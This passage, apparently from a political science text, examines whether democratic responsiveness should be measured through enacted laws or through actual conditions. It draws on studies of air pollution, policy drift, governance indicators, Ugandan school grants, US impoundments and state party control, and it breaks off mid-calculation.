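What people want also depends on what they notice. *Pollution and the public* (Buchanan 2023) followed 319 American metropolitan areas from 2010 to 2018 to find out whether the public responds to air pollution itself or to the policy against it. The study measured public concern by the share of Google searches for terms such as "smog" and "air pollution", policy by enforcement actions under the Clean Air Act, and pollution by satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide. This gas breaks down within a day or two, so it comes mostly from nearby sources. The table gives the estimated change in searches for a typical increase (one standard deviation) in enforcement actions and in nitrogen dioxide.

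| What increased | In the metropolitan area | Across the state |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen dioxide | Searches rose 9% | No detectable effect |
| Enforcement actions | Searches rose 2%, barely significant | Searches fell 7% |

Buchanan attributes this to people using whatever information is easiest to get. They experience the air quality where they live, not the state average, and news organisations and other groups report on state policy more than on what local inspectors do. People therefore respond to conditions they can see or feel and to policies they are told about, so their preferences concern both.

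Buchanan then examined the reverse effect, that of public concern on air quality. When searches in an area rose by one standard deviation, nitrogen dioxide there fell by about 1.1 per cent the following year, but recorded enforcement did not clearly increase. A researcher who measured policy by enforcement actions would therefore have found no clear response to the public, even though the air was getting slightly cleaner. Buchanan attributes the improvement to tools that enforcement records leave out, such as zoning rules and building permits, which let officials keep polluting businesses away. Measuring conditions can capture the effects of policies that researchers did not think to record.

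Buchanan, however, infers the zoning decisions by ruling out other explanations rather than observing them. Drivers who stay at home on smoggy days soon make the trips they postponed, and lasting changes in habits take a decade or more. Concern also had a weaker effect on fine particles, which drift in from hundreds of kilometres away, and this fits a local cause. The argument is plausible, but something else that raised concern and cut emissions in the same places could still account for part of the effect. Concern is also different from political pressure. Hunnicutt and Henderson (2023), in *Air Pollution's Impact on Political Participation in the U.S*, find that pollution reduces participation in politics, so the people with the worst air may search more and press their representatives less.

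### Policies that change while the law stays the same

Policy drift is another reason to measure actual conditions as well as enacted policies. The standard account is the political scientist Jacob Hacker's *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004). Other scholars had concluded that American social programmes survived the 1980s and 1990s largely intact, since most attempts to cut them had failed. Hacker objected that although the programmes had changed little, jobs had become less secure and fewer employers provided health insurance, so the same laws protected people against a smaller share of the risks they faced.

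Hacker saw drift as a political process rather than an accident. Opponents of a programme do not have to repeal it if they can block the bills that would update it. Blocking bills is much easier in Washington, where either chamber, a large enough minority of senators or the president can stop one.

The federal minimum wage can lose value without any change in the law. Congress last raised it in July 2009, to $7.25 an hour. By September 2025 consumer prices were about 51 per cent higher, so $7.25 bought what $4.80 (7.25 / 1.51) had bought in 2009. A list of enacted policies would miss this loss of a third of the wage's value. Gilens's poll-based method would include failed proposals for an increase, but would count each failure equally, whether the wage had lost 3 per cent or 33 per cent of its value.

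Adjusting the legal rate for inflation is one possible remedy, and it works well for minimum wages and housing benefits. It does not work for the changes that mainly concerned Hacker, because no price index measures how much job insecurity has grown beyond what unemployment insurance covers. Even for wages, the adjusted minimum measures policy rather than actual conditions. About 30 states have set higher minimums, and only about one in a hundred hourly workers earns the federal rate or less, so researchers have to look at low-paid workers' actual pay to find out what happened to them.

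Drift alone does not show that voters lack influence. If most people had been content to let inflation erode the minimum wage, Congress would have given them what they wanted by doing nothing. Polls in this period generally found majorities for an increase, so that explanation does not fit here. But researchers still have to compare any decline in conditions with what people wanted before calling it a democratic failure.

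### Judging the plumber

Drift concerns laws whose effects shrink, but Yglesias raises a problem with laws whose effects are large and lasting. He complains that Gilens's measure ranks 2001–2004 above the Great Society years of the mid-1960s. Before Medicare, only about half of Americans over 65 had hospital insurance, and within five years almost all did. In Gilens's data, creating Medicare counts no more than any other change a pollster asked about.

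Yglesias would replace responsiveness with accountability. His essay in Boston Review compares voters to someone who hires a plumber. The customer looks for a plumber with a good reputation, lets him decide how to fix the pipes, and fires him if the repair fails. Gilens had noted that gridlock can improve responsiveness by stopping controversial bills. Yglesias considers gridlock a poor way to govern because it makes it hard for voters to know whom to vote out. By late 2010, Americans were unhappy with the results of Barack Obama's first two years and voted against his party, although Republican senators had been able to block many of its main proposals.

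The analogy depends on the customer being able to tell whether the plumber caused the leak. Devdariani (2022), in *Agency Problems in Political Science*, describes a case in which voters could not tell whether the government was at fault. In late 2014 Georgia's currency, the lari, began to fall sharply against the US dollar. Many Georgians earned lari but had bank loans in dollars, so their debts became harder to repay, and the ruling party lost support. But the dollar was rising against other currencies too, and an independent central bank, not the government, set monetary policy. Devdariani shows that even perfectly rational voters will wrongly blame the government if they can see how well off they are but cannot separate the outside shock from the effects of policy. In the same model, a politician who sees the shock coming can exploit their uncertainty, and voters are worse off overall.

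Holding a government accountable for conditions requires knowing what they would have been otherwise, and so does measuring influence over them. Yglesias's standard also leaves out influence, since people may be happy with the results of a government that never listens to them.

### Luck and the benevolent ruler

Buchanan has defined responsiveness, in a University of Texas at Austin podcast, as the extent to which the public gets what it wants. As a measure of influence this is too generous, because it includes what Brian Barry called luck, or getting what you want without trying. Barry separated a group's *success*, its chance of getting what it wants if it tries, into two parts:

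success = luck + decisiveness

Decisiveness is the amount by which a group's efforts raise its chance of getting what it wants. If arrears have a 60 per cent chance of falling when tenants do nothing and a 70 per cent chance when they campaign, the tenants' success is 0.7, of which 0.6 is luck and 0.1 is decisiveness. An index of satisfied preferences would count the full 0.7 as their influence.

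In the extreme case of a benevolent ruler, arrears may be low only because a dictator happens to dislike debt. The same objection applies to laws, but it applies more strongly to conditions because they can also improve without any ruler's help. Nagel's definition of influence provides a reply, and some invented cases show how far that reply succeeds. In each case, voters currently care a great deal about arrears, and 8 per cent of tenants owe rent.

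| Why arrears are low | Arrears now | Arrears if voters cared little | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An economic boom | 8% | 8% | None |
| A dictator who dislikes debt | 8% | 8% | None |
| A dictator who chooses to follow opinion polls | 8% | 12% | 4 points |
| A government that fears losing the next election | 8% | 12% | 4 points |

The reply works for the boom and for the dictator who dislikes debt, because both would have satisfied voters by luck. It does not distinguish the dictator who reads polls from the elected government. Whether this is a defect depends on what counts as influence.

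Amartya Sen's *Inequality Reexamined* (1992) offers a reason to accept the result. Sen distinguishes *control*, which people have when they make a choice themselves, from *effective power*, which they have when others systematically do what they would have chosen because they would have chosen it. Someone who would choose to live without malaria gains effective power when the authorities wipe it out, even if that person decides nothing about how the swamps are drained. Modern societies are too complicated for people to control most of what affects them, so a definition of freedom that counted only control would leave out much of what they value. Under Sen's definition, the dictator who follows the polls gives people effective power, but the one who merely dislikes debt does not, because he isn't acting on their wishes.

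Others think that democracy requires control. A lecture handout from Colorado State University (2025) defines democracy as a system that gives citizens an adequate and equal degree of control over government, and argues that it is valuable because it protects them from rulers who can impose policies at will. The dictator who follows the polls could stop tomorrow, and nobody could make him start again. A researcher could extend the test by asking whether arrears would still follow opinion if the ruler's wishes changed. Unlike the dictator, an elected government that lost interest in tenants would risk electoral defeat. But this is a question about institutions, and figures on arrears or laws cannot answer it alone.

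Almost everyone wants fewer tenants in debt, so researchers who apply the test to arrears have to compare places or periods in which people give the problem different priority, for example by accepting higher taxes to reduce it. They also have to decide whether they are varying the ends voters want or the means they favour. If voters switched from favouring the housing benefit to favouring a rent freeze, a faithful trustee might change nothing, and arrears would stay the same. This would show that voters had no influence over the choice of method, but arrears might still fall if voters cared more about the problem.

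Cause and effect also run in both directions. Bad conditions make people demand action, so concern would be greatest where the air is dirtiest, and a simple comparison might make concern look harmful. To address this, Buchanan compared concern in one year with pollution in the next, accounting for how polluted each area already was. The estimated effect, a 1.1 per cent fall in nitrogen dioxide, is small, but it indicates how far a condition depends on what the public cares about, which the reply to Barry requires. It does not show which officials acted or what they did.

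## The case for measuring every stage separately

Supporters of the third position want evidence about both laws and actual conditions, so they would measure every stage and estimate how much each affects the next. Buchanan's estimate suggests that air quality responded to public concern, but it doesn't show how. A dataset of laws would show how legislators responded, though researchers would still need air quality measurements to tell whether the air improved.

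In *Démocratiser le processus d’élaboration des politiques*, a French translation of a 2006 chapter, the political scientist Archon Fung (2011) describes a chain that runs from citizens' interests to actual conditions. Citizens form policy preferences from their interests and signal those preferences by voting. The winners receive mandates and make policies, agencies carry out the policies, and results follow.

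Fung identifies four weak points in this chain. Citizens may have unclear or unstable preferences, and elections may give politicians only a blunt signal of those preferences. Politicians and officials may have interests of their own, which voters cannot always keep in check. Finally, the state may be unable to produce the results people want, even when its leaders try. Powell's list of failures does not include this last one.

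Each failure needs its own remedy. For unstable preferences, Fung suggests deliberative polls, in which organisers survey a random sample of citizens, bring them together for several days with briefing papers and experts, and survey them again. After one such poll on crime in Britain in 1994, many participants no longer believed that harsh punishment deters criminals. But better-informed voters will not help much if tenants go unpaid because the benefits office has too few staff.

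### Rules on the books and results on the ground

Economists who rate the quality of governments also have to choose whether to measure laws or results. Kaufmann and Kraay (2008), in *Governance Indicators*, sort ratings into those that measure rules "on the books" and those that measure results "on the ground". They find limits in both and recommend using them together. By results they mostly mean how rules work in practice, for example whether politicians interfere with an anti-corruption agency. Such results are closer to delivered output than to conditions such as income or infant mortality, which they prefer to leave out of governance measures.

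Rules are less clear-cut than they look, although their appeal as a measure is that anyone can check whether a country has, say, a law against bribery. In 2007 Kenya had a constitutional right of access to information, a secrecy act that threatened to cancel it, and a freedom of information act still awaiting approval, so even deciding whether the legal right existed took judgement.

Rules may also have little effect. In 2006 all 41 countries in one index had made it illegal to accept a bribe, and all but three had an anti-corruption commission or something similar. The 41 included the United States, which ranked 23rd out of 207 countries for control of corruption, and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which ranked 200th. Kaufmann and Kraay warn of "reform illusion", in which a government changes a rule only to improve its score with aid donors.

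Researchers also often cannot trace a general rating of results to a particular policy, and many of the scales are arbitrary. For example, a survey may ask people to rate public services from one to five without defining the scores.

Kaufmann and Kraay use elections to show why both kinds of rating are useful. They compared two sets of scores, one for countries' electoral laws and one for how the laws worked in practice, with a 2005 survey that asked households whether their country's elections were free and fair. The scores for law were close to 100 everywhere, and their correlation with citizens' views was slightly negative. The scores for practice had a correlation of 0.46 with those views. Someone with only the legal scores would have thought that every country's elections were in good order, while the survey alone would have shown where citizens were dissatisfied, but not whether to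 blame the law or the people who applied it.

### Scoring the law and its practice

Both sets of election scores came from Global Integrity, a nonprofit that hired local journalists and researchers to assess governments. It paired questions about the law with questions about practice. Global Integrity closed in 2023, according to its Wikipedia article.

According to the Center for Public Integrity, its partner in an assessment of the 50 US states, a journalist in each state answered 92 questions about the law with a score of 100, 50 or 0 and cited the relevant statutes. For 153 questions about practice, the journalist could also give 75 or 25, and had to cite at least three sources, such as interviews, official data or news reports. A second expert, who did not know the journalist's identity, then checked the work. The state's "enforcement gap" was its score for law minus its score for practice.

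Separate scores matter most when they are far apart. Global Integrity (2011) gave Uganda 98 for its legal framework, 51 for implementation and 72 overall, which it classed as "moderate". A country with 72 for both would have received the same overall score. Two years earlier, Global Integrity had given Uganda's laws 99.6, the best legal score it had ever recorded, and found the widest gap between law and practice of any country it covered. It explained that governments that depend on aid often become good at designing laws and institutions to satisfy foreign donors. If so, Uganda's laws may have followed donors' preferences more than voters'.

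Richer countries also have gaps between rules and implementation. The OECD's *Countries continue investing in their anti-corruption and integrity frameworks* (2026) puts the average strength of its members' integrity rules at 63 per cent and their implementation at 44 per cent, a gap of 19 percentage points. The gap is 26 points in partner countries outside the organisation. Most countries have conflict-of-interest policies for judges and prosecutors, but these officials consistently submit the required declarations in fewer than a third of OECD members.

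An implementation gap does not necessarily mean weak transmission, however. If a country's score for law rises from 60 to 80 and its score for practice rises from 40 to 60, the gap stays at 20 points even though practice has improved as much as the law. A government can also narrow the gap by repealing laws. If Uganda had weakened its legal framework from 98 to 60, its gap would have shrunk from 47 points to 9 without any benefit to its citizens. To estimate how much practice changes when the law does, researchers need scores from several years or places and some reason to think that the change in law caused the change in practice.

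### A chain with two links

The simplest useful chain has three variables, each either 0 or 1: the public's preference (P), the enacted decision (D) and the actual condition (W). For the housing benefit, P = 1 means that most voters want an increase, D = 1 means that the law provides one, and W = 1 means that rent arrears fall.

Suppose that P is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that the law matches what voters want with probability 0.9. At first, arrears match the law with probability 0.85, meaning that they fall in 85 per cent of cases when the benefit rises and in 15 per cent when it does not. Later the benefits office develops problems, and the probability that arrears match the law drops to 0.55.

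Voters' influence over the law is the difference that their preference makes to the chance of an increase, which is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The law, in turn, changes the chance that arrears fall by 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. If preferences affect arrears only through the law, the two effects multiply:

influence of P on W = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

Once the office is in trouble, the law's effect on arrears is only 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, and voters' influence over arrears falls to 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

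*Mutual information* describes the same change in another way. It is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For an event with probability q, the uncertainty is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

An observer who has not seen the law has one bit of uncertainty about what voters want. After seeing the law, the observer can guess their preference with 90 per cent confidence, which leaves H(0.9) = 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The mutual information between voters' preference (P) and the law (D) is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Arrears match voters' preference with probability 0.78 at first (0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15) and 0.54 later, so the mutual information between preference and arrears falls from 0.24 to 0.005 bits.

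| Measure | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of P on D | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Influence of D on W | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Influence of P on W | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Mutual information between P and D | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Mutual information between P and W | 0.24 bits | 0.005 bits |

Voters' influence over arrears has fallen to a seventh of its earlier level, but the mutual information has fallen to about a fiftieth. Mutual information shrinks roughly with the square of the effect, so it makes the same decline look larger.

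An index of conditions would show this decoupling but not its cause. Influence over arrears would also have dropped to 0.08 if the office had carried on as before and the legislature had almost stopped responding to voters, so that the law matched their wishes with a probability of about 0.56 instead of 0.9. Hiring more staff at the benefits office would help if the office had caused the drop, but would achieve very little if the legislature had.

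### When conditions follow opinion more closely than laws do

Mutual information obeys a rule called the *data-processing inequality*. If preferences affect conditions only through the decision, and no outside cause affects both the decision and the conditions, then W cannot carry more information about P than D does:

I(P; W) ≤ I(P; D).

Under these assumptions, someone who already knows the law learns nothing more about voters' preferences by looking at arrears. D and W together therefore carry exactly as much information about P as D alone, so W alone cannot carry more than D. Officials who work only from the statute may lose information about what voters wanted, but they cannot recover a preference that the legislature ignored.

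In practice, preferences can often affect conditions without a change in policy, for example when people change their own behaviour. Fung notes that results in education, public safety and the environment depend on what citizens do as well as on policy. People who worry about pollution may drive less even if the law stays the same.

Officials may also follow public opinion directly. Suppose the legislature is deadlocked and the benefit stays at $400 whatever voters want, so the law (D) carries no information about their preferences (P). Benefits officers who sense public sympathy for tenants might still approve more of the doubtful claims. If this made arrears (W) match voters' preference with probability 0.75, W would carry 0.19 bits of information about P.

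Incomplete records can produce the same pattern, as they may have done in Buchanan's study of air pollution. When conditions follow preferences more closely than the recorded decisions do, researchers should look for a missing path and for common causes. For example, a recession can raise arrears and make voters more generous at the same time, which creates mutual information between the two even if voters have no influence.

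### Weaker steering and more noise

In the example with zeros and ones, arrears became harder to predict from the law because the law had less effect on them. When researchers measure conditions on a continuous scale, they may find that conditions have become harder to predict even though the law works as well as ever. Suppose that

W = 0.5D + u,

where D has a variance of 1 and u stands for outside shocks unrelated to D. The slope of 0.5 means that one more unit of D changes W by half a unit. Differences in D contribute 0.5² × 1 = 0.25 to the variance of W. If the variance of u is also 0.25, the law explains half of the variation in conditions. If the world economy becomes more turbulent and the variance of u rises to 2.25, the law explains only 0.25 / 2.5, or 10 per cent. The slope has not changed.

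| Situation | Slope | Variance of u | Variation explained by D |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1/2 | 0.25 | 50% |
| More noise | 1/2 | 2.25 | 10% |
| Weaker steering | 1/6 | 0.25 | 10% |

The share of variation explained is therefore a poor test of whether a government has lost influence over results, and so is mutual information. If D and u are both normally distributed, mutual information falls from 0.5 to 0.08 bits whether the noise has increased or the slope has fallen, so researchers need to estimate the slope as well. Assuming that voters' influence over the law is unchanged, they have lost influence over conditions under Nagel's definition only if the slope has fallen. Extra noise can still do political harm by making it harder for voters to tell whether a policy is working, as Georgians found when their currency fell.

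### Friedman's thermostat

The slope can be very hard to estimate when a government is good at its job. Milton Friedman's *The Fed's Thermostat* (2003) compares US inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature in a room without a thermostat, and inflation afterwards to the temperature in a room with a reasonably good one. The Federal Reserve had learned to adjust the money supply to offset other influences on prices. From 1988 to 1997, as money changed hands faster and faster, it held monetary growth to 3.2 per cent a year. When money began to change hands more slowly, it let monetary growth rise to 7.5 per cent. Inflation stayed low and fairly steady throughout, so someone who looked only at money and prices might have concluded that the two were barely related.

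Nick Rowe, another economist, used the metaphor to warn about statistics. In a passage that The American Prospect quotes at length, Rowe imagines a passenger who knows nothing about cars watching a skilled driver on a hilly road. The driver presses the accelerator harder going uphill and eases off going downhill, so the speed never changes. The passenger could easily conclude that neither the pedal nor the hills affect the car's speed.

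A government could have the same effect on rent arrears data. In this invented example, it tries to hold arrears at 8 per cent by topping up housing benefit in bad years, and every extra $25 a month lowers arrears by one percentage point.

| Year | Arrears without a top-up | Monthly top-up | Actual arrears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | $0 | 8% |
| 2 | 10% | $50 | 8% |
| 3 | 12% | $100 | 8% |
| 4 | 9% | $25 | 8% |

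The top-up works perfectly, but the data show no relationship between it and arrears. Controlling for the state of the economy does not reveal its effect, because the government always pays exactly $25 for each point that the economy would have added to arrears, and no statistical method can separate two causes that always move together.

In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) simulated a controller that continually adjusted its action to hold a variable at a fixed target against random shocks. The action directly affected the variable, but its correlation with the variable was only 0.002, while its correlation with the shocks was −0.999.

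This is a serious problem for estimating how decisions affect conditions, but a smaller one for estimating how preferences affect them. Voters' preferences help to set the target, for example by determining how much debt among tenants the government will tolerate. In a second simulation, Kennaway let the target vary independently of the shocks. The target's correlation with the controlled variable was 0.998, but its correlation with the action was only 0.717, because the action also had to offset the shocks. If a government worked this way, conditions would follow voters' wishes more closely than laws would, even if voters could affect conditions only through the law. The data-processing inequality does not rule this out, because the shocks affect both the law and the conditions.

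Real preferences rarely vary so neatly. Nearly everyone wants low arrears all the time, and a recession may change both what voters will tolerate and how many tenants are in debt. To measure the top-up's effect, researchers need it to change for a reason unrelated to the economy. They could intervene, for instance by running a trial that raises the top-up in randomly chosen cities. They could also use a *natural experiment*, in which events outside their control change the policy in some places and not in others. For example, a court might suspend the top-up in one region because of a drafting error. If arrears there rose to 12 per cent in a bad year and stayed at 8 per cent elsewhere, the difference would show the top-up's effect.

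Even then, officials could spoil the comparison by giving tenants in that region emergency grants. Arrears would stay at 8 per cent, and the top-up would again look useless. Kennaway observes that in some control systems, if changing one cause of a result leaves the result the same, that is a sign that something is compensating.

Ministers can also use the thermostat argument to excuse a policy that has no effect. Information Transfer Economics (2017), an economics blog, objects that Rowe assumes what he sets out to defend. Someone who has only seen the car travel at a constant speed has no evidence that the pedal does anything, so people who know that it works must have learned this in some other way. Friedman could point to the years before the thermostat, when money growth and inflation both swung widely, though the blog questions whether even this settles the matter. The objection is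 a good one, and it applies equally to a minister who claims that the top-up is holding arrears down. The minister should produce earlier or outside evidence, because arrears would also stay flat in a calm economy if the top-up did nothing.

### Cost, extra stages and the missing total

Measuring every stage is a lot of work. The US assessment asked 153 questions about practice in each of 50 states and required at least three sources for each answer, or almost 23,000 references, not counting research on the laws themselves. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, reports that a task force from several countries worked for two years to develop the OECD's indicators. In 2018 Global Integrity narrowed its annual assessment of African countries to practice, which left less to measure but no legal score to compare with the new practice scores.

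Researchers can keep costs down by following a few policies closely instead of rating a whole government. Some of the data already exist, since a benefits office has to record claims and payments to do its job. Other fields have less of this data. According to the OECD, only one in four of its members track whether they are carrying out their anti-corruption strategies.

Researchers do not have to settle the number of stages in advance, which answers the objection that nobody can say how many there are. Fung's chain has seven and Isaza's has five, and a researcher could divide the work of the benefits office alone into receiving a claim, checking it, deciding it, hearing appeals and paying. In a simple chain the effects multiply, so splitting a link leaves the total unchanged. Researchers can therefore start with a few stages and divide a link only when it turns out to be weak. For instance,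 the later effect of 0.1 between the law and arrears might consist of an effect of 0.8 from the law on payments and 0.125 from payments on arrears, which would point to landlords raising rents. If the two figures were reversed, the problem would be in the benefits office.

The most practical complaint about separate measurements is that they do not produce a single score. Global Integrity dropped its country index starting in 2010, and its co-founder Nathaniel Heller explained that such rankings attracted headlines but were too blunt to guide policy. The ranking had also lost some of its appeal because it covered only about 35 countries a year. One reader, who was preparing to discuss Canada's position on the radio, asked for the ranking back because there was no time to work it out from the individual scores.

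Averaging helps when all the scores measure the same thing. On a scale where about 95 per cent of countries lie between −2 and 2, Kaufmann and Kraay estimate a typical error of 0.70 for even the most precise individual ratings they compared. The typical error falls to 0.17 for a corruption index that combines many sources, because the sources' separate errors partly cancel out. This reason doesn't apply to averaging law with practice, since the difference between Uganda's 98 for law and 51 for practice was real. Researchers can combine several measures of one stage and still report the stages side by side.

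If a single figure is unavoidable, multiplying the effects is better than averaging them. In the later period of the worked example, the average of 0.8 and 0.1 is 0.45, which suggests a moderately responsive system. The product is 0.08, which is voters' actual influence over arrears. However, anyone who publishes only the product has accepted that influence should be measured by conditions.

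## How far laws and budgets carry through to results

If agencies almost always delivered what legislatures enacted, and conditions reliably changed as a result, researchers could use laws as a stand-in for results. Studies of how governments carry out their decisions, and of what changes after elections, help show how often researchers can safely do this.

### Seventy agreements in Oakland

In *Implementation* (1973), the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied a programme that largely failed even though hardly anyone opposed it. In 1966 the Economic Development Administration, a federal agency, committed about $23 million to public works and business loans in Oakland, California, hoping to create some 3,000 jobs, mainly for unemployed Black residents. The largest projects were a marine terminal and an aircraft hangar. Three years later the agency had spent only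 about $3 million, much of it on a freeway overpass and architects' fees, and few of the jobs existed.

The money was available, and the city, the port and local employers all wanted it. But they had to agree on matters such as building costs and whom the employers would hire. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decisions that the programme needed. Many of them required several participants to agree, which brought the total to 70 separate agreements. If each agreement has probability *p* and none affects the others, the chance of getting all 70 is *p*⁷⁰.

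| Chance of each agreement | Chance of all 70 | Agreements needed to push the overall chance below half |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | 69 |
| 95% | 3% | 14 |
| 90% | 0.06% | 7 |
| 80% | About 1 in 6 million | 4 |

Governments do finish complicated projects, although the calculation, taken literally, implies that they almost never should. Elinor Bowen, another political scientist, pointed out in 1982 that officials who fail to reach an agreement can try again. With three independent attempts at each agreement, each 90 per cent likely to succeed, the chance of reaching any one agreement rises to 99.9 per cent, and the chance of reaching all 70 rises to 93 per cent. Repeated attempts take time, however, and in Oakland agreements were usually delayed rather than refused. A long chain of agreements is therefore better evidence that a policy will take effect late than that it will never take effect.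 A researcher who checks for results two years after a law passes may be too early.

Pressman and Wildavsky also criticised the programme's design. The agency paid for buildings and relied on the employers who moved in to hire unemployed people. Paying part of each new worker's wages would have required fewer steps. How well a policy achieves its intended results therefore depends partly on how legislators and agencies design it.

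### Officials who decide case by case

Even a program that requires no construction, such as a housing benefit, needs someone to judge each claim. Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that teachers, police officers and welfare workers make policy in practice, because they have discretion over individual cases and far more cases than they can handle properly. They cope by letting queues grow, asking for another document or concentrating on the people who seem easiest to help, and these habits become the policy that the public experiences.

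Two benefits offices could apply the same statute in different ways. One accepts a landlord's text message as proof of rent, while the other insists on a signed lease. If 30 per cent of tenants have no written lease, the stricter office will turn away nearly a third of the people the other would pay. (Some agencies have since moved part of this discretion into software.)

Lipsky's argument is a reason to check payment files as well as statutes. But he based it on observations of many kinds of agencies and did not estimate how much of the variation in services comes from frontline discretion, so researchers can't use it to predict how far payments will differ from what the statutes specify.

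### School grants in Uganda

The economists Ritva Reinikka and Jakob Svensson measured how much of a central government grant reached Uganda's primary schools. The grant was paid for each pupil, to cover costs other than wages, and passed through district officials. Reinikka and Svensson surveyed 250 schools and compared what they had received with what the central government had released for them. Between 1991 and 1995 the average school received about 13 per cent of its grant, and most schools received nothing. Schools in better-off communities received a larger share, which Reinikka and Svensson attributed to their greater bargaining power with officials.

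Measuring support for schools by the budget would have overstated it almost eightfold. But the share that reached schools later rose to more than 80 per cent, after the government began publishing in newspapers the amounts it sent to each district. Schools closer to a newspaper outlet improved more, and Reinikka and Svensson attributed much of the improvement to the campaign. Paul Hubbard objected in a 2007 paper for the Center for Global Development, a think tank, that in the same years the government had also abolished primary school fees and tightened its control over the grants, while foreign donors were watching more closely.

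Hubbard's objection matters to anyone who wants to copy the newspaper campaign. For measurement, the important fact is that the share reaching schools rose about sixfold in less than a decade, so a 1995 estimate of that share would have been far too low by 2001.

### Money the president does not spend

Uganda's grants went missing on the way from the capital to the schools. In the United States, the administration has openly declined since 2025 to spend some of the money Congress appropriated.

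The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 is the main law on when a president may withhold money that Congress has approved. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, explains the rules in its guide *Impoundment Control Act*. The president may delay spending for a few reasons, such as providing for contingencies, or may ask Congress to cancel it. After asking, the president may hold the money for 45 days while Congress is in session. If Congress has not approved the cancellation by then, agencies must make the money available.

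A president can avoid the deadline with a "pocket rescission", a request made so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days are over. President Trump did this in August 2025 with $4.9 billion of foreign aid, and again on 25 September 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended. Roll Call's *Trump's funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) puts the second cancellation at $810 million, taken from health, education and other programmes.

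GAO considers the tactic illegal, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on its legality. According to The UnPopulist's *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services* (2026), the Court let the 2025 cancellation stand at an early stage of the case because the groups that sued probably had no right to. Roll Call's *Court limits funding lawsuits to GAO* (2025) reports that an appeals court had already held, two to one, that only GAO could sue under the Act.

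GAO had not sued by 9 October 2026. It has had no permanent head since the last one's term ended in December 2025. Senator Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, said the acting head was understandably wary of suing without direct approval from Congress. Her remarks appear in a chronology by fedbudgetguy, a newsletter on the federal budget.

Other plaintiffs have relied on different laws. Six states argue that the 2026 cancellation violates the Constitution and the funding acts. On 30 September a district judge temporarily stopped $56 million for housing support services from expiring. *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (Guillén, 2026) reports that the court blocked the freeze in August but also held that courts could not force agencies to pay the grants out.

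An Associated Press analysis in September 2026 put the grants that the administration had cut or frozen at $177 billion. That is about 2.5 per cent of a year's federal spending of roughly $7 trillion, so most of the budget still reaches its recipients. For a particular programme, though, the gap between money approved and money spent can be very large. According to *Government watchdog finds Trump has illegally impounded funding for 4th time*, from Senator Murray's office, GAO found that the Department of Energy had committed 17 per cent of its 2025 money for energy improvements in schools and had spent none of it. Building projects take years to pay for, so the share committed is more informative than the amount spent. GAO concluded that the delay broke the law. On a list of ten GAO decisions that ends in September 2025, GAO found at least one violation in six and none in the other four.

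An index of appropriations would record all of this money as spending that Congress had approved. It is less clear whether voters have lost influence, because the president was elected too. If he withheld money from programmes that most people wanted to cut, their preferences would have affected spending without going through Congress. A researcher could test this by comparing public support for the programmes that lost money with support for those that did not.

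### What a change of party does to policy

Research on American states covers more steps, from elections to living conditions. The fifty states hold frequent elections under similar rules, and some of these elections are so close that the result is effectively random.

In *Incremental Democracy*, Caughey, Warshaw and Xu (2017) estimated how much the winning party affects state policy. They placed each state in each year from 1936 to 2014 on a scale from conservative to liberal. The scale combines nearly 150 policies, such as welfare benefits, abortion rules and the death penalty, and deliberately leaves out conditions such as infant mortality. They then compared states where a Democrat barely won the governorship with states where a Republican barely did, a method called *regression discontinuity*. The two groups should be much alike apart from who won.

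Narrowly electing a Democratic governor made state policy about 0.03 units more liberal by the governor's first year. States typically differ by about 0.9 units (one standard deviation). The effect was close to zero until the 1970s and has been about 0.06 units since 1980, as the parties have moved apart. Caughey and colleagues estimate that even today a Democratic governor would raise monthly welfare payments by only $1 to $2 per recipient. In 2010 the average monthly benefit for a family was $253 in Mississippi and $352 in Massachusetts, so benefits depend far less on the governor's party than on the state.

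The effects also do not build up over time. A narrow Democratic majority in a state's lower house moved policy by 0.05 units after one year, but by the fourth year the estimated effect had vanished. Caughey and colleagues suggest that winning narrowly makes a party more likely to lose its majority later, which lets its opponents reverse the change.

### What a change of party does to conditions

In *Noisy Retrospection*, Dynes and Holbein (2020) collected 47 measures of conditions in American states between 1960 and 2016. They focused on the 28 with the longest records, including income, unemployment, murder, school attendance and carbon dioxide emissions.

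Large differences between states governed by different parties may have causes other than who governed them. In a simple comparison, for example, states under full Democratic control had lower incomes, higher unemployment and more murders. To account for other causes, Dynes and Holbein used *difference-in-differences*, which compares how conditions changed in states where control switched with how they changed elsewhere, and allowed for each state's existing trend. They also used a regression discontinuity design for chambers and governorships that one party had narrowly won.

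| Comparison of Democratic and Republican control | Statistically significant results | Average effect, as a share of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 69 of 112 | Not comparable |
| Difference-in-differences, one chamber or the governorship | 2 of 84 | 0.8% |
| Difference-in-differences, full control of state government | 0 of 112 | 0.9% |
| Regression discontinuity, one chamber or the governorship | 5 of 84 | 0.5% |

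At the 5 per cent significance level, chance alone would produce about 4 significant results in 84 tests. Across more than 18,500 versions of the analysis, 4.7 per cent of results were significant at that level, about the share expected if party control had no effect.

Dynes and Holbein conclude that voters who judge a state government by the economy or the crime rate may be responding to noise. Their results do not support the broader conclusion that laws have no effect on conditions.

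One reason is that the laws changed so little. Suppose that policy is powerful, and that a state one standard deviation more liberal has unemployment half a standard deviation lower. A new governor moves policy by about 0.06 units, or 0.07 standard deviations. The effect on unemployment would then be

0.07 × 0.5 = 0.035,

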